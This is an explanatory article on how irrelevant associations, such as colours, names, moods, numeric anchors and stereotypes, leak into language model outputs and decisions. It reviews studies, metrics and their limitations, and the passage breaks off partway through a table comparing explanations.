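# How irrelevant associations influence the answers and decisions of language models

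## What makes an association irrelevant

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns from a very large body of writing, picking up grammar, facts and associations. An association is a tendency for one concept to make another more probable in the model's writing, as with bananas and yellow, nurses and hospitals, or certain first names and certain countries. A model could not produce a sensible sentence without associations, but they can also shape its answers to questions on which they have no bearing, or ought to have none. This influence is called leakage (unrelated here to leaks of private data).

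In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". The only connection seems to be that American school buses are yellow.

The second case comes from hiring. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models read résumés and job descriptions and decide whether to offer each candidate an interview. The résumés came in pairs that differed in one detail, which in some pairs was a name that hints at the candidate's race. In four of the models, names that suggest a Black candidate raised the interview rate by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

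Anyone who reads the answer about the bus driver can see that it is odd. In the hiring case, each yes or no looks normal on its own, and the influence of the name only appears when someone compares how often the two versions get a yes.

"Irrelevant" also means something different in the two cases. A liking for yellow is almost no evidence about a person's job, whereas a name is some evidence of race, which correlates with many other things. Most people still think an employer should not use that information.

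### How a model learns what goes with what

The text that a model receives is the prompt. The model reads it as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely this one is to come next. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, uses the example "Thanks for all the". The word "fish" gets some probability of coming next, and so does every other word the model has. The probabilities start out as raw scores. If z_i is the score of token i, then

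P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

which makes every probability positive and makes them add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. A setting called the temperature controls the pick. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token; at higher temperatures less probable ones get more of a chance.

Training uses the same task on text whose continuation already exists. The model predicts each next token, and its loss is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the actual next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) attribute these models' knowledge of language and of the world to repeating this one task over a very large corpus.

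Language models are trained to predict the next word, and this training does not separately label which associations are relevant. Texts about school buses mention yellow more often than other texts do, so a model lowers its loss by raising the probability of either term after the other has appeared. Whether two words concern the same person, or whether an employer may lawfully act on the connection, affects the loss only to the extent that it affects which word comes next.

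Some of the vocabulary for describing associations in language models comes from psychology. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, timed 12 high school students as they confirmed that two strings of letters were both words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as "bread" and "butter", and 940 for unassociated pairs such as "bread" and "doctor". This effect is called semantic priming. The halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the influence of an overall impression of a person on ratings of their particular traits. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed each of 118 students one of two films of the same Belgian instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his looks and accent irritating, and most of the students whom the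 experimenters asked denied that their liking for him had affected such ratings. Using the same terms for people and language models does not prove that the mechanism is the same. In the priming experiment an association changed how quickly students answered correctly, whereas in a language model it changes which answer the model gives.

The bridge from people to machines was a test that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, a vector, which an algorithm derives from the company the word keeps. Theirs, called GloVe, came from 840 billion tokens of web text and gave each word 300 numbers, based on counts of the words that occur within ten words of it. Two vectors that point in similar directions have a cosine near 1. To measure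 whether a word w leans toward one set of words A (say, pleasant ones) or another set B (unpleasant ones), the test takes

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B

and then compares the average lean of two groups of target words, in units of their standard deviation. The result cannot exceed 2. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names came out as more pleasant than African American names, at 1.41. Male names leaned toward career and female names toward family, at 1.81.

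With a related method, Caliskan and colleagues measured how strongly the embedding associated 50 occupation words with women, and compared this with the share of women in those jobs in the United States in 2015. The correlation was 0.90. The same vectors therefore contain a harmless preference for flowers, an accurate picture of the labour market and a racial stereotype. All three come from counts of which words appear together, and nothing in the vectors distinguishes one kind of association from another.

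GloVe gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so these results don't describe how a present-day model answers a question. But the internal vectors of newer models still depend on co-occurrence. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) ties the vectors of next-token predictors to counts of which words follow which contexts, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the point to hierarchies of concepts. Co-occurrence may not be the only source of this geometry, since *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) examines training setups where a geometry of meaning emerges without it.

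### Uninformative, overweighted, off-limits

An attribute, meaning a property that the prompt states or implies of someone or something, is uninformative when the right answer is equally probable with it and without it:

P(answer | attribute) = P(answer)

GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". Koalas eat eucalyptus, but people who like koalas do not. Idioms are an even clearer example. In another prompt that Gonen and colleagues tried, a woman "got cold feet" when it was her turn to speak, and a day later she stayed at home because of an injury. GPT-4o had to fill in what she had hurt and wrote "ankle", although the prompt had given no information about her feet.

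*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) uses logical implication as the criterion. Liking koalas implies nothing about a person's favourite food, so any shift in a model's answer toward koalas counts as leakage. This works for the koala example but is a poor general rule, because many clues that don't imply an answer still make it slightly more or less likely, and a good guess should take them into account.

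This is the situation of an overweighted attribute. It carries some information, and the model treats it as carrying far more. The bus driver belongs here, and Bayes' rule puts a size on the error. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 0.3% of people drive school buses, and that liking yellow is 1.5 times as common among them as among everyone else, 15% against 10%. Out of 100,000 people, 300 drive school buses, and 45 of those like yellow. Of the other 99,700, 9,970 like yellow. The probability that a person who likes yellow drives a school bus is then

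45 / (45 + 9,970) ≈ 0.45%

up from 0.3%. The 15% and the 10% do not matter separately, only their ratio does. For "school bus driver" to be more likely than not, liking yellow would have to be more than 330 times as common among the drivers as among other people. A model that usually gives this answer is giving the clue far too much weight.

At temperature 0, a model gives its most probable answer every time, even if that answer has a probability of only 4%, so the frequency of an answer does not measure the probability the model assigns to it. But the top answer must still be more probable than any other. If the most common job in this invented population employs 3% of people, the clue has to multiply the probability of "bus driver" by about ten to make it the top answer, and the facts justify a factor of only 1.5.

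A better objection is that the model predicts text, not people. Writers seldom mention that a man likes yellow for no reason, and if the next sentence is about his job, the two are probably connected, as in a riddle or a picture book. A model that has absorbed this habit could predict the text correctly and still be wrong about the man. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a relatedness "stronger than would be expected in natural distributions", which does not settle whether the distribution is of people or of texts. They do liken many of the results to children's stories, and they grant that whether the behaviour is good or bad depends on the use. That seems right, because making the man a bus driver suits a story for four-year-olds but is a mistake as a guess about an actual person.

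A decision should leave out an off-limits attribute even when the information is real and given the correct weight. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that more information usually makes for better decisions, but they point to the blindfold on statues of Justice and to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose fair rules without knowing their own ethnicity, sex or talents. An employer might have good statistics about a group and still owe each applicant a decision that ignores those statistics. Which attributes are off-limits depends on the decision, and group differences should count in some decisions, such as medical ones.

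Researchers do not always say which of these they mean. Chen and colleagues treat a visit to a cosmetics store as uninformative about the visitor's gender, and hold that an unbiased model should abstain or give all genders the same probability. This is doubtful as a statistical claim, since the customers of cosmetics stores are surely not evenly split by gender. It is defensible as a rule about what a model should assume about a stranger, but such a rule makes the clue off-limits, and the case for it has to come from ethics rather than from data about shoppers.

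### Changing one thing and comparing

The practical way to test whether an attribute influences a model is to change only that attribute and compare the outputs. The two inputs form a counterfactual pair. Both may contain a version of the attribute, such as two different names, or one may omit it and serve as a control prompt, such as "His favorite food is" without the mention of koalas.

In studies of people, it is hard to change one detail and keep everything else the same. Nisbett and Wilson had to run a follow-up study with the sound off to make sure that their instructor had not simply looked nicer in the film where he acted warmly. A recruiter who is shown the same application twice also can't be made to forget the first time. Both problems are easy to avoid with a model. Christian and Mazor stress that this makes it possible to identify bias in a single decision, while studies of people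 can find it only in averages.

In their own experiment, they wrote 65 scenarios in which someone must say yes or no to a person, for example to a loan or a promotion. They wrote a version of each scenario for every combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts, and another 65 prompts that left out race and gender. For each prompt they recorded the log-odds of "yes", ln(P(yes) / P(no)). A value of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. On average, the information about race and gender moved the log-odds by 1.34 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, and by 3.85 in OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

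A shift of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, but it need not change any decision. For example, a model that goes from 99.9% to 99.998% sure of "yes" has shifted by about that much. The average also ignores direction, so it would be large even if the shifts favoured no particular group. Christian and Mazor therefore checked whether race and gender helped to predict the responses after accounting for the responses without that information. Race and gender did help in both models, so at least part of the shift consistently favoured some groups.

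Arcuschin and colleagues instead looked only at pairs in which the decision flipped, and compared how many flips went each way. A model's output varies from run to run, so some decisions flip by chance, but these flips should go in both directions about equally often. A significant surplus in one direction is evidence that the attribute caused the extra flips. This measure misses changes in confidence too small to flip a decision, which log-odds would detect, but it counts changes that would matter to an applicant.

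Changing only one detail in a prompt is hard. When Christian and Mazor removed gender from a scenario, they also had to change "he" or "she" to "they", which altered the grammar along with the information. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to write their variations, and it occasionally produced an unlikely person, such as a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. Chen and colleagues found that even gender-neutral concepts shifted their models slightly toward female pronouns, compared with the control prompts, so the wording of a control can have a small effect. A name chosen to signal race may also suggest an age or a social class.

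Even a flawless pair shows only that an association influences the output, not that it is irrelevant. A model that handled the yellow clue exactly by Bayes' rule would fail a test that required identical outputs, because its probability for "school bus driver" would correctly rise from 0.30% to 0.45%. The correct difference is zero for an uninformative or off-limits attribute, but for a weak but legitimate clue it is a small number that someone has to calculate from data about the world.

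### Bias as a shift and bias as a wrong

Papers in this field use "bias" in both a descriptive and a normative sense. Arcuschin and colleagues use it descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of an attribute, and treat whether the shift is unfair as a separate question. They found, for example, that QwQ-32B offered interviews 4.0 percentage points more often when the résumé showed ability in Spanish. The same shift could be a sound preference for a job at a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients, but it looks more like an accident of association for a job that involves no Spanish.

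Caliskan and colleagues go further and call bias in the descriptive sense a precondition of intelligent action, since it is just prior information. An earlier draft of their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), argued that prejudice is a special case of bias, recognisable only by its harmful consequences, and that purely algorithmic methods therefore cannot eliminate it. The claim about recognising prejudice is convincing for off-limits attributes, because one cannot learn from any amount of text which true regularities a society has decided not to act on. It is less convincing for the other two kinds, where one can compare the model's guesses with the facts. And once people have decided that an attribute is off-limits, an algorithm may well be able to enforce the decision. The published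 version is closer to this view and recommends that developers spell out what behaviour is acceptable.

The two senses lead to different judgments in the hiring case. In a field experiment that Caliskan and colleagues cite, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to American employers, varying only the names, and candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. The shift that Arcuschin and colleagues measured in four models is in the opposite direction. Someone who cares about the overall result might defend that shift as slightly offsetting the employers' preference, while someone who thinks a name should play no part in the decision has to object to both the shift and the preference.

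## How a word in the prompt pulls the output toward its associates

The school bus driver and the eucalyptus leaves are answers to prompts from a set of 109 that Gonen and colleagues wrote by hand to find out how common such answers are. They define leakage as an "undue" influence of the meaning of words in the prompt on the model's answer. Each test prompt contains a concept, such as koalas, and is paired with a control prompt without that concept. The pair counts as leakage if the test answer is closer in meaning to the concept than the control answer is.

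The concepts include colours, foods, animals, occupations and names that double as ordinary words. Some of the answers make no sense. Given a prompt in which John likes tigers, a small Llama 2 model from Meta wrote that John's father works "as a tiger in a zoo". A larger Llama 2 model gave a man called Cedar a friend who lives in a treehouse, and GPT-3.5 named Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" as a postman's favourite song.

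Some prompts use idioms, like the one in which "cold feet" led to a hurt ankle. In another, a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project, and the model fills in the colour of the envelope he later uses to send out invitations. GPT-3.5 made it bright green. This is harder to justify than the koala answer, because a reader might suspect that a man's love of koalas is relevant to the next sentence, but nothing in the story about the project is green.

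### Leak-Rate

To turn "closer in meaning" into a number, Gonen and colleagues used three automatic measures of similarity. BERTScore compares two texts token by token. SentenceBERT gives each text a single vector and takes the cosine between the vectors, and the third measure does the same with vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Each pair of prompts then gets a score:

- 1 if sim(concept, test answer) > sim(concept, control answer)
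- 0 if sim(concept, test answer) < sim(concept, control answer)
- 0.5 if the two similarities are equal

The Leak-Rate is the average score, as a percentage. Here are four invented pairs, with the similarity to the concept in brackets:

| Concept | Control answer | Test answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| koalas | pizza (0.12) | eucalyptus leaves (0.58) | 1 |
| yellow | teacher (0.20) | school bus driver (0.41) | 1 |
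| doctor | "Imagine" (0.15) | "Hey Jude" (0.14) | 0 |
| ants | pasta (0.10) | pasta (0.10) | 0.5 |

The Leak-Rate is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 4 = 62.5%. If the concept had no effect, each answer would be equally likely to be the closer one, so the rate over many pairs would be about 50%.

Gonen and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 at four temperatures (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5), sampling ten answers per prompt where they could. All 13 models were above 50% on all three measures, and the lowest rate was 61.2%. GPT-4o's rates were 76.9% with BERTScore, 70.4% with SentenceBERT and 85.0% with OpenAI's vectors.

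A rate of 76.9% does not mean that 76.9% of the answers leaked, since half of the pairs would count as leaks by chance. Suppose that a share q of the answers leaks and always ends up closer to the concept, while the rest split evenly. Then

Leak-Rate = q + (1 − q) / 2 = (1 + q) / 2

and q is twice the Leak-Rate minus 1. On this rough assumption the three figures for GPT-4o correspond to 54%, 41% and 70% of answers. That is still a lot, but these are prompts that Gonen and colleagues designed to provoke leakage, so the figures say little about how often it happens in ordinary use.

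Llama models come in a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. The instruction-tuned versions leaked more. With BERTScore, the rate rose from 69.6% to 78.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and from 66.8% to 72.6% for the smallest Llama 2. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) The difference was too small to be significant only for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Gonen and colleagues suspect that the extra training rewards answers with more content ("eucalyptus leaves" is less generic than "pizza"), but they did not test this explanation.

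The Llama models also leaked most at temperature 0, which rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause of leakage. The concept changes which answer is most likely, and a higher temperature weakens the effect. The OpenAI models showed no clear trend with temperature.

Two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study judged 109 pairs of answers from each of two models, choosing the answer more closely related to the concept, or neither. Their judgments gave the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3 a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, while the automatic measures gave 71.2% to 77.3%. The two people mostly agreed, with a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation that reaches 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.68. Between people and BERTScore it was only 0.39. The automatic measures therefore seem good enough to show that a model leaks on average, but one shouldn't trust them on any particular answer.

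Gonen and colleagues also translated the prompts into Chinese and Hebrew, replacing idioms that had no equivalent, and made mixed prompts that begin in one of these languages and end in English. Human judges put GPT-4o's Leak-Rate between 70.6% and 78.4% in the four settings. In the mixed prompts, the Chinese or Hebrew word for koalas still produced "eucalyptus leaves" in English. This is good evidence that the meaning carries over, since the Chinese and Hebrew words share no letters with the English one.

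### What the rate leaves out

Leak-Rate measures how often an answer moves toward the concept, not how far. In the table above, the test answers are on average 0.165 closer to the concept than the control answers. If the first test answer's similarity were 0.13 instead of 0.58, and the second's were 0.21 instead of 0.41, the average difference would shrink to 0.0025, but the Leak-Rate would still be 62.5%. A model could score 100% even if each test answer were only slightly closer to the concept than its control answer.

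The result also depends heavily on the similarity measure. For GPT-4o's Chinese answers, SentenceBERT gave a Leak-Rate of 48.9%, which means no leakage, and OpenAI's vectors gave 80.8%. SentenceBERT's figure is probably low because it was trained mostly on English text and represents Chinese poorly. But the measures disagree in English too. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) ran the original prompts on four of Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion model leaked the most according to BERTScore (83.0%) and the least according to SentenceBERT (73.9%). A ranking of models by Leak-Rate is therefore likely to change with the similarity measure.

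Smilga added 720 prompts about colours. In 330 of them, a colour comes first and the model has to supply something else, such as a job. In another 330, it has to supply a second colour, and in the remaining 60, the colour is hidden in a name or an idiom, as with a student called Ivory. Smilga expected more leakage when the answer was itself a colour, because a model could simply repeat the first one. On average, there was less. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model, which tended to repeat colours. After a cake with tangerine orange icing, for example, it made the candles tangerine orange as well.

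Repetition raises the Leak-Rate even when it is harmless. If the prompt says a house is green and the model continues that someone saw "a green house", the answer is very similar to "green", although nothing irrelevant has leaked into it. The smallest models had a different problem. The 0.5-billion-parameter model put a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black, emerald green, chestnut brown or coral orange. It had the lowest Leak-Rate of the four models on the colour prompts (about 61% on both measures), but that isn't a strength, because it ignored relevant context as well as irrelevant context.

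The control prompts are another weakness because most of them drop a whole sentence, so the test prompt differs from its control in length and topic as well as in the concept. A sentence about any animal might make an answer about leaves or grass more likely, and such an answer would count as a leak from "koalas". A stricter test would swap koalas for tigers and check whether the answer changes to match. The instruction before the prompt can also matter. When Chen and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to "complete the sentence", about a third of the responses were conversational remarks that restated the prompt or commented on the concept. These remarks resemble the concept for reasons unrelated to leakage, so Chen and colleagues had to tell the model to supply only the missing words.

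### Newer models and longer texts

All 13 original models are now old. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement in October 2026 with 246 concepts and nine models. Every model had a Leak-Rate above 50%, even when the prompt linked the concept to someone other than the person in the question. But eight of the nine are small models with open weights, and the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025.

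For stronger models, the best evidence comes from stories. Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for stories about children with meaningful names. In the model's stories, a girl called Coral lived in a coastal town and collected seashells, and a girl called Melody played the violin in Harmonyville. When the researchers asked for a recipe to cook in a blue pan, the model suggested blueberry pancakes. Even after they removed the names and pans from the text, Leak-Rates were between 58% and 79%.

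In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) used a design that avoids several of the problems with Leak-Rate. They gave a model one of 15 words, such as "violin", "entropy" or "invoice", and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories whose prompts had contained different words, and had to decide which story belonged to a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. Because both prompts had the same form, the second copy could do better than chance only if the stories carried information about the particular word.

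When the prompt said only "your word is" followed by the word, the reader matched the word to the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five main models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2) and 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. These numbers overstate the problem, because a writer given a word and then asked for a story might well conclude that the story should use the word. The better test is the version in which the word was a secret and the model was told not to mention or hint at it. No story contained the word itself, but the reader was right in 71% to 79% of cases for every main model except GPT-5.4. One model whose secret was "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant".

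GPT-5.4 scored 42%, significantly below chance. It matched "entropy" correctly every time and "bracket" never. When Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 read GPT-5.4's stories instead, they scored 43% and 50%, so the stories contained little that another model could use. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and models of the same generation differed too much to safely guess how the new ones would do.

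How much the word leaked depended heavily on the kind of text. Short jokes did not leak it, because the models kept repeating the same jokes. Claude Opus 4.6 used one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Five-paragraph essays leaked the word only in Llama 4. In a story, the model has to choose the setting, the characters and the plot, and the word can tip each choice between options that are about equally good. Moving the word from the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, to the user's message raised the reader's accuracy for every model, including from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek.

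*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that an instruction to avoid a concept nearly eliminated explicit mentions of it, but the resulting text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that didn't mention it.

### Moods that spread

An irrelevant sentence can change the tone of an answer as well as its subject. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this expression leakage. They wrote 60 openings such as "Her passion is" and put a positive, a neutral or a negative sentence in front of each, for instance "I lost my keys on the way here." They generated another 600 prompts automatically from web text. A classifier trained on Twitter posts then estimated how positive, neutral or negative each completion was. A pair of completions counted as a leak if the classifier gave the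 added sentence's mood a higher probability in the test completion than in the control.

In 12 Llama and Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters, the rate was 65% to 77% on the handwritten prompts and 61% to 82% on the automatic ones. Negative sentences generally had a stronger effect than positive ones. Instructing the models to ignore irrelevant information did not help consistently. On the handwritten prompts, the rate fell from 65% to 60% in one Llama model but rose from 67% to 71% in one Qwen model.

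The influence is less clearly undue here. One prompt reads "I missed the morning bus again. The music sounded", and a person in a bad mood may hear music differently. In another, a woman receives an angry phone call before a painting "reveals" something, and the model continued with a dark secret about her husband's past, which is a good continuation for fiction. The case for calling it leakage is stronger with "Her passion is", because losing a set of keys once shouldn't change what a person is passionate about.

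Köprü and colleagues found that larger models within a family leaked less emotion, at least among the instruction-tuned ones. In their Llama base models, leakage of meaning also fell with size, from 83% to 69% on the handwritten prompts. Smilga mostly found the opposite, as did Holtzman and West, who detected no leakage in the stories of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters but measured 84% at 70 billion. Some of the disagreement must come from the tasks. A very small model may repeat its prompt, which can be mistaken for leakage, or write a second sentence that ignores the first, which makes leakage seem lower. These studies don't establish that leakage will disappear as models grow, or that it must get worse.

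The effect of instruction tuning is also unclear. Instruction tuning lowered the emotional leakage of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 67% on the handwritten prompts but raised it from 64% to 72% on the automatic ones.

### Social attributes in stories

When the word in the prompt describes a person, its associates include stereotypes. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 recent models for short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 attribute values with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model and language, or about 650,000 in all. Three language models then recorded what else each story revealed about the character, across 19 attributes such as age and profession.

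To find associations, Le Jeune and colleagues computed the lift of each pair of values a and b, where a is the one in the prompt:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 5% of all characters but 15% of Jewish characters worked in finance, the lift would be 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how far each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and the researchers called it harmful if the median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

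All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones each. All of them gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries disproportionately often, and 12 disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. More capable models did no better, even though they do very well on standard tests of social bias. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes. Such tests present a stereotype and check whether the model endorses it. In the stories, the model fills in the details itself, and the pattern appears only when someone counts those details over thousands of stories.

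The associations also varied with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them. For example, a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the models connect with developing countries.

Unlike Leak-Rate, lift measures how strong an association is. But it compares a model's stories with the same model's other stories, not with the world, so it can't show whether the association is irrelevant. The link from old age to retirement, for example, has a high lift but is correct. So the panel also had to say whether each pattern was common in real life. Lift is also insensitive to values that are already common. It can never exceed 1 / P(b), so if 60% of all characters were women, the lift of "woman" could not rise above 1.67, however strong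 the stereotype, and the pair would never reach the list. An attribute may also stand in for another. Le Jeune and colleagues think that some harmful associations with Christians in English really concern working-class Latin American immigrants, whom the models tend to portray as Christian.

### Priming by form and theme

A prompt, like training text, can prime a model's later answers. It can affect the structure of a sentence as well as its content. In English, a gift can be described as "The woman gave the man the book" or "The woman gave the book to the man". In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) put a sentence with one of two such structures before an unfinished sentence, such as "The lawyer saved the", and let seven base models complete it. All seven used the first sentence's structure more often than they did after no sentence, a sentence about something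 else, or a sentence with the other structure. This happened even when the two sentences shared no words or subject matter.

The effect was generally stronger when the unfinished sentence reused a character from the first one. Completions that copied the first sentence's structure also scored as closer to it in meaning. In the model Phi-2, their average cosine similarity with it was 0.36, against 0.26 for the others, although the sentences were unrelated. This does not show whether the similar structure causes the similar meaning or the reverse. Sentences with the same structure share small words like "to", and this alone may raise the score. The program that sorted the completions also made a fair number of mistakes with the "to the man" type. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful with Leak-Rate, because an answer may resemble the first sentence of a prompt in wording and form,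 and a similarity measure does not distinguish this from a resemblance in meaning.

Priming can still affect a model's output after unrelated text intervenes. In *ImplicitMemBench*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed 17 models an evocative passage, for example about a volcanic eruption or an Arctic expedition, followed by two turns of neutral technical text. The models then did a creative task, such as inventing a name or a slogan. In the control version, a dry technical specification replaced the evocative passage. GPT-4o-mini compared the two outputs and scored the theme's influence on a scale where anything up to 5 means none and 45 to 60 means strong. Each model's average score was between about 43 and 52.

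Qin and colleagues treat this as a memory skill that a good assistant should have, and count a higher score as better. Whether it is a skill depends on the request. A user who has been discussing volcanoes may want a slogan with volcanic imagery, or may have moved on to another product. The models with the strongest priming also broke more of the constraints in their instructions (the correlation was 0.63), so at least some of the influence interfered with the task. The scores are also less reliable than they look, because a language model judges what counts as an echo. It would help to know how that judge scores two outputs that both follow a neutral passage.

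### Numbers as anchors

The questions in the examples so far had no correct answer, but questions about numbers often do. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models in two ways.

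For 60 questions they used the classic procedure. They asked how many fjords there are in Norway, and whether the number is higher or lower than 2,500, and then asked for the number itself. They did this 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and computed the anchoring index:

index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

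If the anchors were 500 and 2,000 and the median answers were 800 and 1,400, the index would be 600 / 1,500 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The models' averages ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, to 0.62 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o averaged 0.34.

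In another 40 questions, the number was plainly irrelevant. In one prompt, a slot machine stopped on 114, and the model was then asked for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Huang and colleagues measured the average relative difference between answers with and without the slot machine, and called a question anchored if the difference was statistically significant and larger than 20%. By this standard, 12.8% of the questions were anchored for GPT-4o, 5% for a large Qwen3 model that reasons before answering, and 67.5% for the small Llama model.

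The figures for the smallest models are probably too high. The relative difference ignores direction, so a model whose answers vary a lot from run to run will show a large difference even without an anchor. The significance test guards against pure noise, but noise can still lift a small effect over the 20% line. Other work reaches the same general conclusion with less noisy methods. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measures how anchors shift the probabilities of possible answers in six open models, and finds effects that are mostly in the expected direction but differ greatly in size. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) turns estimation questions into multiple-choice questions and traces the path of the anchor's influence inside the model. This path differs between model families and changes with instruction tuning.

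A more basic problem with the fjord question is that the anchor may be informative. Someone who asks whether a number is higher or lower than 2,500 probably has a reason to mention 2,500, so a model that doesn't know the answer might sensibly treat it as a weak clue. In that case, the correct index is above zero. To separate reasonable from unreasonable influence, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, attributed the same numbers to an unrelated random-number generator in one version and to a reliable reference source in the other. The high anchor was always 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5.

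Jhang's index uses logarithms, so that a given ratio between two estimates counts equally for small and large quantities:

AI = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

The selectivity score is the difference between the two versions:

S = AI(informative) − AI(irrelevant)

Suppose the true answer to a question is 120 and the anchors are 180 and 80. When the anchors are presented as random numbers, a model estimates 126 after the high anchor and 114 after the low one. When they are attributed to a reference source, it estimates 168 and 90. Since ln(180 / 80) ≈ 0.81, the irrelevant index is ln(126 / 114) / 0.81 ≈ 0.12 and the informative index is ln(168 / 90) / 0.81 ≈ 0.77. The difference, S, is about 0.65, so the anchors move this model's estimates much more when they come from a reference source than when they are random.

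In Jhang's autumn 2026 tests, the index for random numbers was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model running without its reasoning mode, which means its estimates moved almost as far as the random numbers did. The index was 0.04 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and also small for two much newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered the index to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

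A model can get a selectivity score near zero either by copying every number or by knowing the answer and ignoring both sources. Ignoring both is right here because the "reliable" numbers are wrong by a factor of 1.5. In Jhang's preliminary runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. A model that resists an irrelevant number on a question of fact may therefore do so only because it knows the fact, and it could still follow the number when it has to guess.

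## Whether the association must belong to the person asked about

In most of the prompts so far, the irrelevant fact was about the person in the question. For example, the model reads that a man likes koalas and then has to name his favourite food. So there are at least three possible explanations for why it answers "eucalyptus leaves".

The model may be building an exaggerated profile of the man from the one fact it has about him. On this profile explanation, leakage is a bad inference about a person.

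According to the presence explanation, the word "koalas" makes related words more likely later in the text without the model inferring anything about anyone. This happens regardless of who likes koalas or whether anybody does.

The relevance explanation is based on the fact that readers usually assume a writer mentions something for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice made "be relevant" one of his maxims of conversation. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later proposed a presumption of relevance, by which a listener may expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) describes both principles. A model that has learned from writing that fits this expectation may continue a text as if the koalas were going to matter.

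The explanations make different predictions about what happens when the prompt changes:

| Change to the prompt | Profile | Presence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
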